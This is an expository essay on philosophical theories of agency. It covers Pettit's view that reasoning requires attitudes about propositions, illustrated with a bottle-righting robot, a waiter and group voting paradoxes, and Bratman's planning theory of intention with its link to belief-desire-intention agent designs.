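According to Pettit, a system counts as an agent only if it meets three kinds of standard, at least roughly and in normal conditions. Attitude-to-evidence standards concern how beliefs respond to perception. If a bottle falls over in plain view of the cylinder robot, the robot should stop believing the bottle is upright. Attitude-to-attitude standards concern how beliefs, desires and intentions fit together. For example, the robot should not believe one bottle is both upright and on its side. Attitude-to-action standards concern how behaviour fits those attitudes. If the robot wants a bottle upright and believes the bottle has fallen within reach, it should reach for the bottle and not roll away.

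The robot meets these standards because an engineer built it to meet them, and natural selection has done much the same for animals. When the robot falls short, it can do nothing to improve. If glare from a lamp misleads it about a fallen bottle, it will leave the bottle alone until the light changes or the engineer fixes the problem. The engineer could reduce its mistakes by adding a rule that makes it scan twice in bright light. But the second scan would be triggered by the glare and not by a goal of getting its beliefs right, because all the robot's goals are about bottles.

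In his Oxford lectures, *Minds that Speak*, Pettit (2019) describes this limit in terms of intention. Even a very simple agent does some things intentionally, such as setting a bottle upright, but it may be unable to act intentionally on its own attitudes, for example by checking whether its beliefs respond properly to the data.

### Checking two beliefs for consistency

Suppose a waiter reads on a booking form that nobody at table six eats meat, and believes it. An hour later he sees a woman at table six eating lamb, and believes that too. Call these propositions p and q. They can't both be true, but he learned them at different times and from different sources, and he is busy, so he goes on believing both. The automatic processes that usually keep his beliefs consistent have failed.

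Unlike the robot, the waiter can ask whether p and q are consistent. To do this, he has to think about the propositions themselves and want to know how they are related. He might try to imagine a situation in which both are true. When he fails, he comes to believe that p and q are inconsistent. This belief will probably lead him to give up p or q. To decide which, he compares his evidence for them. He saw the lamb himself, whereas someone else filled in the form weeks ago, so he stops believing that nobody at table six eats meat.

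The new belief helps because it gives his automatic processes another input. They did not respond to the conflict between p and q while he held the two beliefs separately, but they are much more likely to respond once he also believes that p and q cannot both be true.

The same kind of check can connect an end with the means to it. Suppose the waiter intends every guest to have a clean glass at eight o'clock, and believes that this will only happen if he washes some glasses by half past seven. He could still fail to form an intention to wash anything, perhaps because he is distracted. If he asks what his plan requires, he can come to believe that "every guest has a clean glass at eight" will be true only if "I wash some glasses by half past seven" is true. He may then form the intention to wash them, or decide that clean glasses aren't worth the trouble and give up the end. Either way, he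 no longer intends an end without intending the only means to it.

The robot also takes means to its ends, rolling toward a distant bottle before trying to lift it. But its program takes it from one movement to the next without any belief about how the movements are connected. Pettit says only that his account of reasoning about beliefs presumably applies to practical reasoning too, and the philosopher John Broome denies that it does.

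### Rationality without reasoning

Pettit treats reasoning, unlike rationality, as something an agent does. An agent reasons when it intentionally asks how propositions are related and adjusts its attitudes to fit the answer.

In his 2019 lecture on reasoning, Pettit points out that even someone who can speak may draw a conclusion as the robot does, without a belief linking it to the premises. The conclusion just comes to her, as the answers to long sums come to some savants. It may be rational, but she has not reasoned her way to it.

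Linking beliefs help people find and correct their mistakes because, Pettit suggests, they are usually general. Suppose someone argues that if the café is open, its lights are on, and its lights are on, so it must be open. A friend can reply that if Rex is a cat, Rex has four legs, and Rex does have four legs, but Rex is a dog. The friend has tested the link in another case and shown that it doesn't hold. The first speaker can now stop making this kind of inference. If her conclusion had simply come to her, she could still have given it up when she found the café door locked, but neither she nor her friend would have had a link to examine.

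Reasoning doesn't always make people more rational. The waiter could wrongly conclude that two propositions are inconsistent and give up a true belief. He could also reason correctly that he has to wash the glasses and then fail to do it. Pettit claims that reasoning lets an agent try to improve its own rationality, and a robot that never tries may still be more rational than a person who tries badly.

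### Why a bigger robot still could not reason

If the engineer teaches the robot to recognise more shapes or gives it extra goals, such as sorting the glasses, its new beliefs and goals will still be about things on the table. The robot cannot aim to make two propositions consistent unless it can represent propositions and the relation of consistency.

Learning by trial and error could make the robot considerably more rational. Suppose its two cameras sometimes give different locations for a bottle, which can leave it with conflicting beliefs. After many failed grasps, it learns to rely on the left camera whenever the two differ. Its beliefs then fit the evidence and one another better. However, they improved because failed grasps changed the robot's habits, and the robot never checked whether two propositions could both be true. The waiter, by contrast, could notice his mistake before he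 acted on it.

A harder case is a robot with a program that searches its stored beliefs for contradictions and deletes the less well supported of any two that conflict. The program represents propositions, or at least sentences, and detects relations between them. Pettit could reply that the program is one more automatic process, since the robot does not run it in order to find anything out. In a 2025 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he draws a similar line for animals. A dog constantly forms new beliefs as it runs around, but he thinks it does not intentionally do anything in order to form one.

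Pettit's level therefore requires an agent to represent propositions and their relations, and to be able to use these representations to pursue a goal. Given his definition of reasoning, it is hard to argue that representing more objects, having ordinary goals and learning habits would be enough for it. Critics have more room to challenge the definition, by arguing that reasoning does not have to involve asking how propositions are related, or that automatic processes could do everything that makes reasoning worth having.

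### Why Pettit thinks reasoning needs symbols

An agent can look at a bottle, turn it around and compare it with another one. How an agent could pay attention to a proposition is much less obvious. The waiter's belief that nobody at table six eats meat directs his attention to the guests, and he needs something else to direct it to the proposition itself.

Pettit answers that a sentence can do this. People normally use "the bottle is upright" to say that the bottle is upright, but they can also use it to present that situation without claiming that it is real. Drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, Pettit gives three kinds of example. Asked what someone else believes, a speaker may answer, "The bottle is upright." She may say of herself, "The bottle is upright: that is what I believe." Or she may ask, "The bottle is upright: is that really so?" In each case the sentence gives her something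 definite to think about, and she can ask whether it and a second sentence could both be true.

The symbols in this argument could be pictures instead of words. Two sketches of the same table, with the same bottle upright in one and on its side in the other, could also help an agent see that two situations exclude each other. But the sketches would have to stand for ways things could be, and the agent would have to be able to produce or recall them when it had a question to answer. It is also hard to draw "if the bottle falls, the glass will break", and much reasoning relies on "if" and "not".

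Jerry Fodor objected to theories on which thought depends on language. He argued that a child must already be able to represent what a sentence describes in order to learn what it means, so learning the sentence cannot give the child this ability. The objection is less of a threat to Pettit's account than it may seem, because a creature could represent a bottle as upright before learning the sentence. Even the cylinder robot can do this. On Pettit's account, the sentence adds the ability to make the bottle's being upright an object of attention. This leaves open whether anything other than a symbol could provide that ability.

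### The Tortoise and Achilles

Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in 1895 that creates a difficulty for any theory on which people reason by means of beliefs about what follows from what. In a simplified version, the Tortoise accepts two premises:

1. p
2. If p, then q

Achilles tells the Tortoise that it must now accept q. The Tortoise asks why, and Achilles says that q follows from the premises. The Tortoise is happy to write this down as another premise:

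3. If (1) and (2) are true, then q

But the Tortoise still does not accept q. Achilles points out that q follows from all three premises, so the Tortoise adds a fourth, that if (1), (2) and (3) are true, then q is true. However many premises it adds, it will never reach the conclusion. The usual lesson is that nobody can apply a rule only by consulting a further rule. At some point, a reasoner has to go from the premises to the conclusion without first accepting another premise that the step is allowed.

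Pettit argues that the waiter's belief that p and q are inconsistent is a linking belief, which does not work as a premise. If it did, the waiter would need a further belief about what to do about the inconsistency, another about how to apply that one, and so on, and he would never change his mind about table six. On Pettit's account, someone following a rule of reasoning attends only to the situations that the rule connects and does not have to consult the rule itself. They can turn the linking belief into a premise, but they will then need a different linking belief, or a habit, to get from the longer list of premises to the conclusion. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, agrees that some linking belief must play a different role from a premise if the regress is to stop.

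Pettit concedes that reasoning always relies on processes that the agent does not control. The waiter can decide to ask whether p and q are consistent, or to look at the booking form again. But once he believes that they are inconsistent and that q is better supported, he has to stop believing p automatically, much as the robot stops believing that a bottle is upright. If his automatic processes were completely broken, reasoning would be useless to him. The waiter differs from the robot in that he can deliberately give these processes a new belief to respond to.

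Pettit makes several other concessions, partly in response to the complaint that he makes reasoning too intellectual. A reasoner doesn't need the concept of a reason. They also don't need to be able to state the rule they follow, as long as they recognise in each case that the conclusion follows. And they don't have to reason actively all the time. Pettit compares a reasoner to a singing cowboy who lets his cattle go their own way and steps in only if something goes wrong. People can leave most of their thinking to habit, provided that they would start to reason actively if they noticed a problem.

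This makes Pettit's view more realistic, since people seldom stop to ask whether their beliefs are consistent. But it also makes the view harder to test. While their habits work, a person who is ready to reason and one who only has good habits may think and behave the same way. To tell them apart, we would have to watch what they do when their habits fail.

People also eventually run out of definitions. Someone can identify a rectangle by its four straight sides and four right angles, but they cannot keep defining "straight" in terms of other words forever. They must learn some rules from examples, and any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, suggests that people solve this problem with the help of others. On this account, examples dispose a person to go on in a certain way, as they might dispose even a pigeon, but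 people also assume that they are all picking out the same property. When they disagree, they look for something that might have misled one of them, such as poor light, so a person can get the rule wrong by their own standards. If this is correct, reasoning may depend on other people as well as on symbols. In the 2019 lecture, Pettit leaves open whether reasoning requires people to be willing to check their judgments against one another's.

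### Groups that vote on connected propositions

Pettit's 2007 paper also argues that group agents must reason in order to be rational at all. People can act together without forming a group agent. Pettit gives the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child but have no settled way of deciding what they would do in a different emergency. A company or a club has procedures for such decisions, so it can adapt how it pursues its goals as circumstances change.

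Suppose a group forms its judgments by majority vote. Three partners in a restaurant want to know whether they can host a wedding. They vote on whether the kitchen can cope (p), whether they have enough staff (q), whether they have enough glasses (r), and whether all three of these things are true. The votes follow the pattern in Pettit's example:

| | p | q | r | p and q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
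| Partner A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Partner B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Partner C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each partner is consistent, because each rejects one of the first three propositions and therefore rejects the last. But the group accepts p, q and r separately while denying that they are all true. If it acted on these judgments, it might book extra staff for the wedding and then turn the couple away. The partners may not notice the problem if they vote on the questions months apart.

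Changing the voting rule does not easily solve this. In a 2002 paper, Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that no procedure can meet all of several conditions that seem reasonable. The procedure must work for every combination of consistent views the members might hold, and it must give each member's view equal weight. It must treat all propositions alike, so that the group's judgment on each depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and the same pattern of votes always leads to the same result. The group's judgments must also be consistent, and for every proposition it considers, the group must accept either the proposition or its negation.

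A case with three judges shows why these conditions conflict. The judges have to decide whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a contract and they broke it.

| | Contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |

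Two judges accept that there was a contract, two that there was a breach, and two that the defendant is not liable. Since the procedure gives all judges equal weight and treats all propositions alike, the court must either accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it holds that the defendant broke a contract but is not liable, which is inconsistent. If it rejects them, it must accept their negations and hold that the defendant is liable although there was no contract and no breach, which is also inconsistent. The argument applies to any procedure that meets the conditions, not only to majority voting. List and Pettit's theorem covers groups of two or more.

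A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. It could let one person decide everything, but then its judgments would just be that person's. It could leave some questions open, but then it may be unable to act when it needs to. Or it could treat some propositions differently from others. For example, the partners could vote only on p, q and r, and work out the answer about the wedding from the results. Their judgments would then always be consistent, without anyone having to check them.

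Pettit thinks that a fixed rule like this would often serve a group badly. In the restaurant case, it would commit the partners to hosting a wedding that all three believe they cannot host. They might do better to treat the conflict as a sign that one of their earlier votes was wrong, and count the glasses again. Which judgment they should change depends on the evidence, but the rule always protects the votes on p, q and r. Pettit concludes that a group needs feedback on its own judgments. Its members have to see what the group has accepted so far, notice when its judgments conflict, and decide together which one to revise. The group has to do what the waiter did when he compared his two beliefs about table six.

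The group case shows that a system can be irrational even if all its parts are rational, and that reasoning can be a good remedy. It is much weaker evidence that reasoning is a distinct level for individuals. The partners can give their restaurant feedback only because each already knows how to recognise an inconsistency. The example therefore depends on individuals being able to reason, so it cannot show how they come to do so or why they would need to.

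The theorem does not apply to individual minds either. A brain doesn't have to give all its sources of information equal weight, and the robot with two cameras improved because it learned to weight its sources unequally. Pettit does not claim that individuals need to reason to be rational, since he thinks their design secures most of their rationality.

Even some groups can act like a single agent without reasoning. Pettit accepts that a bee colony can do this, adjusting to changes in food and danger, although each bee only does what it is more or less programmed to do. A flock of birds might find food across varied surroundings because each bird moves toward any food it detects and stays close to its neighbours. Pettit thinks human groups are different because their members have to go along with the group intentionally, even if sometimes unwillingly. So the argument that groups need to reason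 applies only to groups whose members form their own judgments on connected questions.

### Pettit's later statements of the view

In *Minds that Speak*, Pettit argues more cautiously that creatures like us who could speak would more or less inevitably come to judge and reason, but says that speech may not be necessary for either. This is compatible with the proposed level, because a creature that had beliefs about propositions and used them to reason without language would still have reached it.

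Pettit also relates the yes-or-no judgments people express in speech to the degrees of confidence that guide their behaviour. Someone can judge that a train leaves at six without being certain, as long as they regard the alternatives as unlikely or not worth worrying about. Degrees of confidence may come first in explaining what an agent does, but he thinks judgments can make the content of a person's beliefs more articulate and produce confidence when it is needed.

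In *When minds converse*, Pettit (2025; dated 2024 in O'Madagain's review) turns this into a general theory of what makes human minds special. He argues that our ability to speak made our minds special, not the other way round. O'Madagain lists six capacities that the book tries to explain in this way. Judgment, reasoning and a reflective kind of perception involve handling information. The other three concern values, holding people to them, and relating to one another as persons.

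Pettit outlined the first steps of the argument in his interview with Carroll. He imagines creatures much like humans who have only just acquired a simple language, with signs such as "lion" and "zebra". They depend on one another to survive, so they benefit from sharing information, and those who give unreliable reports can expect unreliable reports in return. One of them sees something moving in the distance and asks a companion on higher ground what it is. The companion peers at the animal and answers, "Lion." By making the effort to answer, she has learned something. She may then realise that she can ask herself questions and make the same effort to answer them. Pettit calls this thinking, and he regards it as a social practice that the creatures have turned inward. He contrasts this with the view, which he associates with Descartes, that people could already think before they used speech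 to express their thoughts.

Disagreement then gives the creatures a reason to examine their evidence. In O'Madagain's example, one hunter says that the deer are in the valley and another says that they are on the mountain. They have to hunt together, so each needs to be able to support their claim. Pettit suggests that reasoning together helps people show that they have judged carefully, and lets them trace a disagreement to different premises or to different views about what follows from them. O'Madagain finds the account plausible for humans but doubts that only conversation could give a creature reason to examine its evidence, since a lone hunter with conflicting evidence about its prey would also benefit from looking again.

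The later argument raises the question of whether Pettit has described one level or two. A creature that asks itself "What is that animal?" and climbs a hill to find out is intentionally trying to form a belief, which neither the robot nor, in Pettit's opinion, the dog can do. But its question is about an animal, so it does not obviously need beliefs about propositions. It would need them if it then asked whether "that is a lion" fits with "there are no lions on this side of the river". A creature could perhaps ask the first kind of question without being able to ask the second, in which case it could think, in the sense Pettit used in the interview, but could not reason.

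## The case that hierarchical plans for the future mark a level

An agent could reason well, for example by noticing that two of its beliefs conflict, and still decide what to do afresh at every moment. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) argues that people differ from such an agent because they settle questions about the future in advance and build later decisions around the answers. He treats intentions as elements of partial plans, and he has defended and revised this theory ever since.

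### What a plan does for a traveller

In January, Ana decides to visit her brother in Lisbon in June. She could have gone in May, and her beliefs and desires favoured neither month. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that people can settle on one of several conflicting options even when they all seem equally attractive. Ana's decision is a future-directed intention, a commitment now to do something later. It settles when she will go, so she can plan the rest of her year on the assumption that she will be there then.

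At first the plan contains almost nothing else, but it gives Ana problems to solve. In February, she books a week's leave from 8 June. In March, she compares the plane with the train, decides to fly, and then has to choose a flight. She picks one that leaves at seven in the morning, so in May she has to work out how to reach the airport before the trains start running. She books a taxi. The plan is hierarchical because each of these decisions is a means to something broader that she has already decided to do.

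The plan also limits the options she has to consider. When a friend invites her to a festival in Wales on 10 June, she declines without comparing it with Lisbon. If she reopened the question for every invitation, her decision in January would not have spared her any deliberation. She would think again if something important changed, for example if her brother took a job in Brazil.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) distinguishes two ways a plan can be partial. A temporally partial plan covers some periods and not others, as when Ana leaves Thursday afternoon free. A structurally partial plan fixes an end and leaves the means open. Structural partiality lets people change the lower parts of a plan while keeping the higher ones. In an example from *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017), a student keeps the plan to earn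 a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law.

### Consistency, coherence and stability

Plans can serve this purpose only if they fit together and last. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) therefore holds that planning agents are subject to norms of consistency, means-end coherence and stability.

The 1984 paper defines a weak and a strong form of consistency. Intentions are weakly consistent if they could all belong to one plan that does not contradict itself. They are strongly consistent, relative to the agent's beliefs, if that plan could also succeed while those beliefs are true. Suppose Ana intends to catch the seven o'clock flight and to have breakfast on the way at a café she believes opens at nine. Her intentions are weakly consistent, because nothing in the plan itself prevents her from doing both, but not strongly consistent, because she could not do both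 if the café opens at nine.

Desires don't have to meet either standard. Bratman can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today without being irrational, even if he knows he can't do both, but he would be irrational if he intended to do both.

Means-end coherence requires an agent to fill in its plan over time with as much detail as it believes the plan needs to succeed. Ana can still be coherent in January without having chosen a flight. She would be incoherent if she believed that tonight was her last chance to book, still intended to go, and did not intend to book. She could fix this by booking or by giving up the trip.

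Leaving details open makes it easier to keep plans consistent. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch and to buy a book afterwards. The plans conflict if she has already decided to pay for the book in cash, but not if she hasn't decided how to pay, since she could use a credit card.

A plan's stability is its resistance to reconsideration. People usually leave a plan alone without deciding to. For example, someone who already has a plan may see an advertisement for cheap flights to Rome and carry on reading. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises cases like this, in which not reconsidering is a habit and involves no deliberation. He evaluates such habits partly by their consequences, so a habit can be good even if it sometimes makes a person miss a better option.

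### Aiming at two targets

Bratman uses the strong form of consistency to argue that aiming at a result is different from intending it. He is arguing against what he calls the Simple View, which is that people must intend to do whatever they do intentionally.

He starts with someone playing a difficult video game where the goal is to guide a missile into a target. The player doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in the way he was trying to. It seems clear that he hits it intentionally. Now suppose he is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally. If he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit target 2, because he was trying to hit both in the same way and with the same doubts.

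Finally, suppose that the games are linked, and the player knows this. He can hit either target for a reward, but if both missiles are about to strike, the machines shut down. It can still be sensible to try for both. If each attempt would succeed three times in ten, independently of the other, trying for one target gives him a 30 percent chance of the reward. Trying for both gives him a 42 percent chance of hitting exactly one target and getting the reward (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

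He tries for both and hits target 1, again intentionally. According to the Simple View, he must have intended to hit target 1, and by the same reasoning, target 2. But he knew that he couldn't hit both, so these intentions would violate strong consistency and make him irrational. He isn't irrational, so Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither. He aimed at each target and intended only something weaker, such as to try for each.

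A defender of the Simple View could say that the consistency norm applies only to intentions about the future. Bratman replies that the player may have formed his intentions that morning, as part of a plan for the day, and that they must still fit the rest of that plan when he acts. He adds that nobody holds beliefs about the present to a lower standard of consistency than beliefs about the future.

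Another defence is that the player intentionally hits one of the two targets, but not target 1 in particular, and that he intended to hit one of the two. Bratman accepts this description of someone who fires a single shot at two targets close together. In the linked games, however, the player uses each target to guide a different hand, and he stops trying when he sees that he has hit target 1.

The example matters for levels because it shows that an agent could steer toward a result without having a state that belongs in a plan. A two-armed version of the cylinder robot could reach for two bottles when there was room for only one to stand, and stop when either was upright. Similarly, a job applicant can aim at two full-time posts that start on the same day by applying for both, but she can't sensibly plan her life around having both, for example by renting a flat near each office. The argument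 relies on the consistency norm, so a philosopher who rejects the norm can keep the Simple View.

### Whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires

Robert Audi, Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland all argued that an intention is nothing more than certain beliefs and desires. If they are right, planning may be only a complicated use of states that simpler agents already have.

Desires alone can't explain why intentions have to be consistent, since it is often reasonable to have desires that conflict. Paul Grice proposed that someone who intends to do something wills it and also believes that they will do it as a result. The belief would explain this requirement, because beliefs have to be consistent with one another.

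Bratman objects that people can intend to do things without believing that they will. A cyclist plans to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he starts riding. He still plans to stop, though he believes neither that he will nor that he won't.

Grice could require only that the cyclist think he is more likely than not to stop. But a planner needs to be able to combine separate intentions into one plan, and this weaker requirement would prevent that. Suppose the cyclist thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he will stop at the bookshop and, independently, a 60 percent chance that he will phone his mother this evening. The chance that he will do both is only 36 percent, so on the weaker account he could intend to do each but not both.

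Another kind of reduction concerns the norms. Gilbert Harman observed that people who intend to do something normally think they will do it, which is why it is a joke to say that your retirement is taken care of because you plan to win the lottery. Some philosophers conclude that a person who intends an end but not the necessary means simply has inconsistent beliefs about what they are going to do. Bratman replies that people can be wrong about their own intentions, according to Elijah Millgram's review of Bratman's 2018 essay collection, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. For example, Ana might believe she has decided to book the flight when she has been putting the decision off. She believes that she will go, that she has to book first, and that she will book. These beliefs are consistent, but her plan lacks a means she knows it needs.

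These replies work best against accounts that identify an intention with a particular belief. Bratman's 1984 argument against reducing intentions to beliefs and desires is only indirect, as he says. He sketches a theory that treats intentions as separate from both, and takes its plausibility as support for it. A reductionist could respond that some long-lasting desires, together with beliefs about when to act on them, fill every role Bratman gives to intentions.

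Even if that is right, it would not settle whether planning is a level. People could have a new capacity because their beliefs and desires are organised in a new way, just as a clock can tell the time although none of its gears can. Reductionists would also have to show that simpler agents could plan if they merely had more beliefs and desires of the kind they already have. Work on reinforcement learning also suggests that planning may not need intentions.

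### Building a planner one capacity at a time

Creature construction is a method for working out what a psychological capacity is for. Grice proposed in 1974 that philosophers imagine a series of creatures, which he called pirots, and develop a psychological theory for each. They would then compare the results with real creatures and start again if something was missing. The notes *Creature construction approach to philosophical psychology, after Grice (1974)* explain that the main purpose is to justify a term such as "belief" by showing what kind of creature would give it a meaning. Bratman took up the method in *Valuing and the Will* (2000).

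A creature that lives by gathering berries might have beliefs and desires, and always do what its strongest current desire favours. It would eat the sour berries beside the path because it is hungry now, although it knows there are sweet ones an hour away. We can fix this by letting it compare the likely results of its actions before it acts, so that it walks past the sour berries.

The creature now has a coordination problem. Two valleys have equally good berries, and leaving a basket today in the valley it will visit tomorrow would help. But its beliefs and desires favour neither valley, and it won't choose between them until tomorrow. If it can form future-directed intentions, it can pick the east valley today and leave the basket there.

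If the creature planned every step of tomorrow's walk, a flooded stream would ruin the plan. With a partial plan, it can decide to go to the valley and leave the route open until it sees the water. The plan should be stable enough that the creature doesn't turn back whenever it smells something slightly better, which would waste the basket, but it should still turn back if it sees a bear.

The creature can use a policy to answer a question it faces every day, such as how many berries to leave on a bush so that it keeps producing. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram, 2013) describes policies in Bratman's theory as open-ended plans that specify what to do in all cases of a certain kind. Some policies are about deliberation itself. A creature that often quarrels with its neighbours might adopt a policy of giving its anger no weight when it decides how to share food. Bratman uses such policies to explain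 which desires a person identifies with. Harry Frankfurt used higher-order desires for the same purpose.

Each addition solves a problem that the previous creature had. This gives us a reason to want the new capacity, but it doesn't prove that it is the only solution. According to Millgram, Bratman offers a model of one kind of agency and leaves open whether other psychological structures could solve the same problems.

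Some new abilities don't require a new kind of state. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman argues that the capacity to plan one's own activities over time, along with certain further elements, is enough for people to act together on a small scale. *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, which responds to this argument, imagines a construction firm that promises to build cooperative creatures without any element fundamentally different from those that individual planners need. So on Bratman's account, the important break comes before creatures cooperate in this way.

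### Why planning counts as a new step

Bratman calls the ability to settle on coordinating plans "a kind of universal means", because it is useful for pursuing very different goals. Eyesight and strength are also useful for many goals, so this alone doesn't make planning a level. Bratman makes the stronger claim that planning lets people achieve complex goals they could not otherwise achieve.

The argument for a separate level would be that a planner can decide now what to do later, and that its later thinking will treat the decision as fixed. The berry gatherer could not do this even with sharper eyes, more desires and better foresight. It may predict that it will go to the east valley, but that prediction is only a belief, which it should revise if it starts to prefer the west. If the two valleys are equally good, it has no basis for predicting which one it will choose.

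The strongest challenge to treating planning as a level is that an agent with unlimited computing power could recalculate the best action at every instant, using everything it knew. Bratman and colleagues accept that this may be a plausible model of an ideal agent. Such an agent could even deal with the two valleys with a fixed rule for ties, such as always going east, and a prediction that it would follow the rule. If we count unlimited computing power as an increase in a simpler capacity, then planning adds much less, and the case for calling it a level looks weak.

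But no real agent has unlimited computing power. The number of possible courses of action grows so quickly with their length that even a much faster agent could search only slightly further ahead. Planning is therefore more plausible as a level among agents with limited time and knowledge than among all possible agents.

### What hierarchy saves

Suppose Ana's trip involves 12 decisions with 4 options each. If she treats the whole trip as one problem, she faces 4^12 = 16,777,216 possible sequences of choices. Considering one sequence per second without stopping would take her about 194 days.

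Now suppose she divides the trip into the journey out, the stay and the journey home, with four decisions in each. Each part has 4^4 = 256 possible sequences, so she has to consider only 3 × 256 = 768. At the same speed, this takes her less than 13 minutes.

The calculation assumes that Ana already knows how to divide the trip. Some problems can't be divided. For example, a lock might have twelve dials with four positions each and open only when every dial is right. It gives no sign when the first four dials are correct, so someone who doesn't know the combination may have to try all 16,777,216 settings. Three separate locks with four dials each would take at most 768 attempts.

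The three parts also have to be independent, which means that the best choices in one don't depend on what Ana chooses in the others. If she has a single budget for the whole trip, an expensive hotel may rule out a convenient flight. In the worst case, she has to check every combination of the three parts, which again gives 256^3 = 16,777,216 sequences. If only the two journeys affect each other, for example because return tickets are cheaper, she has 256^2 + 256 = 65,792 sequences to consider. She could make the parts independent by setting a separate budget for each, but she might then miss the best trip overall.

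A computer program can divide a search like this without having intentions, since it may find a complete route in stages, print it and keep no record. Commitment becomes useful when the search is spread over time. Ana can consider 256 options for her journey when she plans it in March, and 256 for her stay when she plans that in May, but only if her March decisions still hold in May. If she reopens them all each time she makes a new one, she has to consider the whole trip again. The argument for planning as a level therefore depends on both hierarchy, which makes the problem small enough to solve, and stability, which lets her keep the parts she has already solved.

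### From limited resources to an agent design

Bratman worked with David Israel and Martha Pollack, researchers at SRI International, to turn this into a design for artificial agents. In a 1988 paper, they criticised two research traditions. Decision theorists took an agent's options as given and asked which was best. AI researchers wrote programs that worked out a series of actions to reach a goal, but usually assumed that the world would not change while the programs ran. A real agent takes time to think, and meanwhile the world may change in ways that make its conclusions useless.

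The design stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately, and the intentions form plans. It also has a library of recipes for action, which are beliefs about which actions would achieve which results. An agent can therefore know how to get to a bookshop without planning to go there.

Options can come from a means-end reasoner, which suggests ways to fill in the agent's partial plans, or from an opportunity analyser, which suggests options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter then removes options that conflict with existing plans. The agent weighs the remaining options and adds whatever it chooses to its plans. The filter has to be much quicker than full deliberation, or it would save no time. It could, for example, check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. A simple filter will sometimes let through an incompatible option or block a compatible one.

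Bratman and colleagues add a filter override to stop the agent from following its plans blindly. The override picks out some options that are incompatible with those plans but important enough to consider anyway. An agent is cautious when an incompatible option makes it reconsider its plan, and bold when it carries on regardless. They illustrate this with Rosie, a repair robot that has come to fix a computer display. Rosie has brought a new picture tube because it assumed the old one had burned out.

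| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| She could repair the old tube, which would be slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because working this out costs more than it saves |
| She could repair the old tube, but it will soon fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, because she ends up with the same plan |
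| There is a spare tube, worse than the one she brought | Carries on | Yes |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers, and comparing them would be quick | Carries on | No |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

No design could get every case right. To reconsider only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, Rosie would have to know the result in advance, and then she could adopt the new option without deliberating. A designer can only choose a policy that works well on average. Suppose reconsidering takes ten minutes and saves an hour in one case out of ten. It then saves only six minutes on average, so Rosie should be bold, even though she will sometimes waste an hour. If new tubes were very expensive, she should be more cautious.

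This is why an agent can keep its plans stable without being stubborn. It also explains why plans should be partial, since an agent that can't foresee the details would waste time planning them. Some earlier AI systems used partial plans only as steps toward a complete plan, which they finished before acting. Bratman and colleagues wanted agents to act on partial plans and fill them in along the way.

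Other researchers developed the approach into a family of belief-desire-intention systems. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working example was PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as the system's information, desires as its motivation, and intentions as the results of its deliberation. These systems show that engineers can build something with the structure Bratman describes, but not that human minds have the same structure or that an agent without it could not do as well.

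### Whether the norms are a myth

A system can benefit from consistent plans without being irrational whenever its plans conflict. Joseph Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* and Niko Kolodny's *The Myth of Practical Consistency* challenge the idea that norms such as consistency have a force of their own. As Millgram describes this position, what matters is whether an end is valuable, and having adopted it makes no difference. On this view, Ana has a reason to book a flight if visiting her brother is worthwhile and the flight would help her do it, and her decision to go doesn't add to that reason.

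Bad plans make this objection more persuasive. Suppose a man intends to poison his neighbour but never gets round to buying the poison. He violates means-end coherence, but he has no reason to buy the poison. Bratman could say that the norm only requires him to buy it or give up the plan. Critics can reply that he should give up the plan anyway because it is terrible, and that the norm gives him no further reason to do so. They can argue similarly about consistency. If Ana intends to be in both Lisbon and Wales on 10 June, she will probably waste money on a ticket, which is reason enough to drop one of the trips. Apart from such reasons, the demand for coherence may be only a liking for what Kolodny calls "psychic tidiness".

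Bratman's original answer was that people with limited time and knowledge do better if they follow the norms. This explains why it is good to be a planner in general, but not why someone should follow the norms in a particular case where breaking them would do more good. The philosopher J.J.C. Smart raised the same problem for utilitarians who follow rules because doing so usually has good results. He accused them of rule worship if they kept to a rule when they knew that breaking it would be better. Likewise, Ana seems to be guilty of plan worship if she keeps to her plan when she knows that ten minutes of reconsideration would lead to a much better holiday.

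### The reply from self-governance

Bratman now gives the further reason that the norms track conditions of governing one's own life. Stanford News (2018) quotes him as saying that fitting plans together coherently, consistently and stably is part of thinking in a unified way about what one is doing.

Bratman's account begins with self-governance at a single time. Following Frankfurt, he says that a person governs their own action when their stand on what to do guides it, which requires them to have a stand. If Ana intends to be in Lisbon and in Wales on the same day, she has no clear stand on how to spend it. The same is true if she intends to go to Lisbon but refuses to take the only means of getting there.

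Governing one's life over time requires more than controlling one's future behaviour. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without steering toward them. His plan works, but he is not governing himself while the ropes hold him. Bratman thinks self-governance over time requires a person to govern themselves at each relevant moment and their intentions at different moments to be connected.

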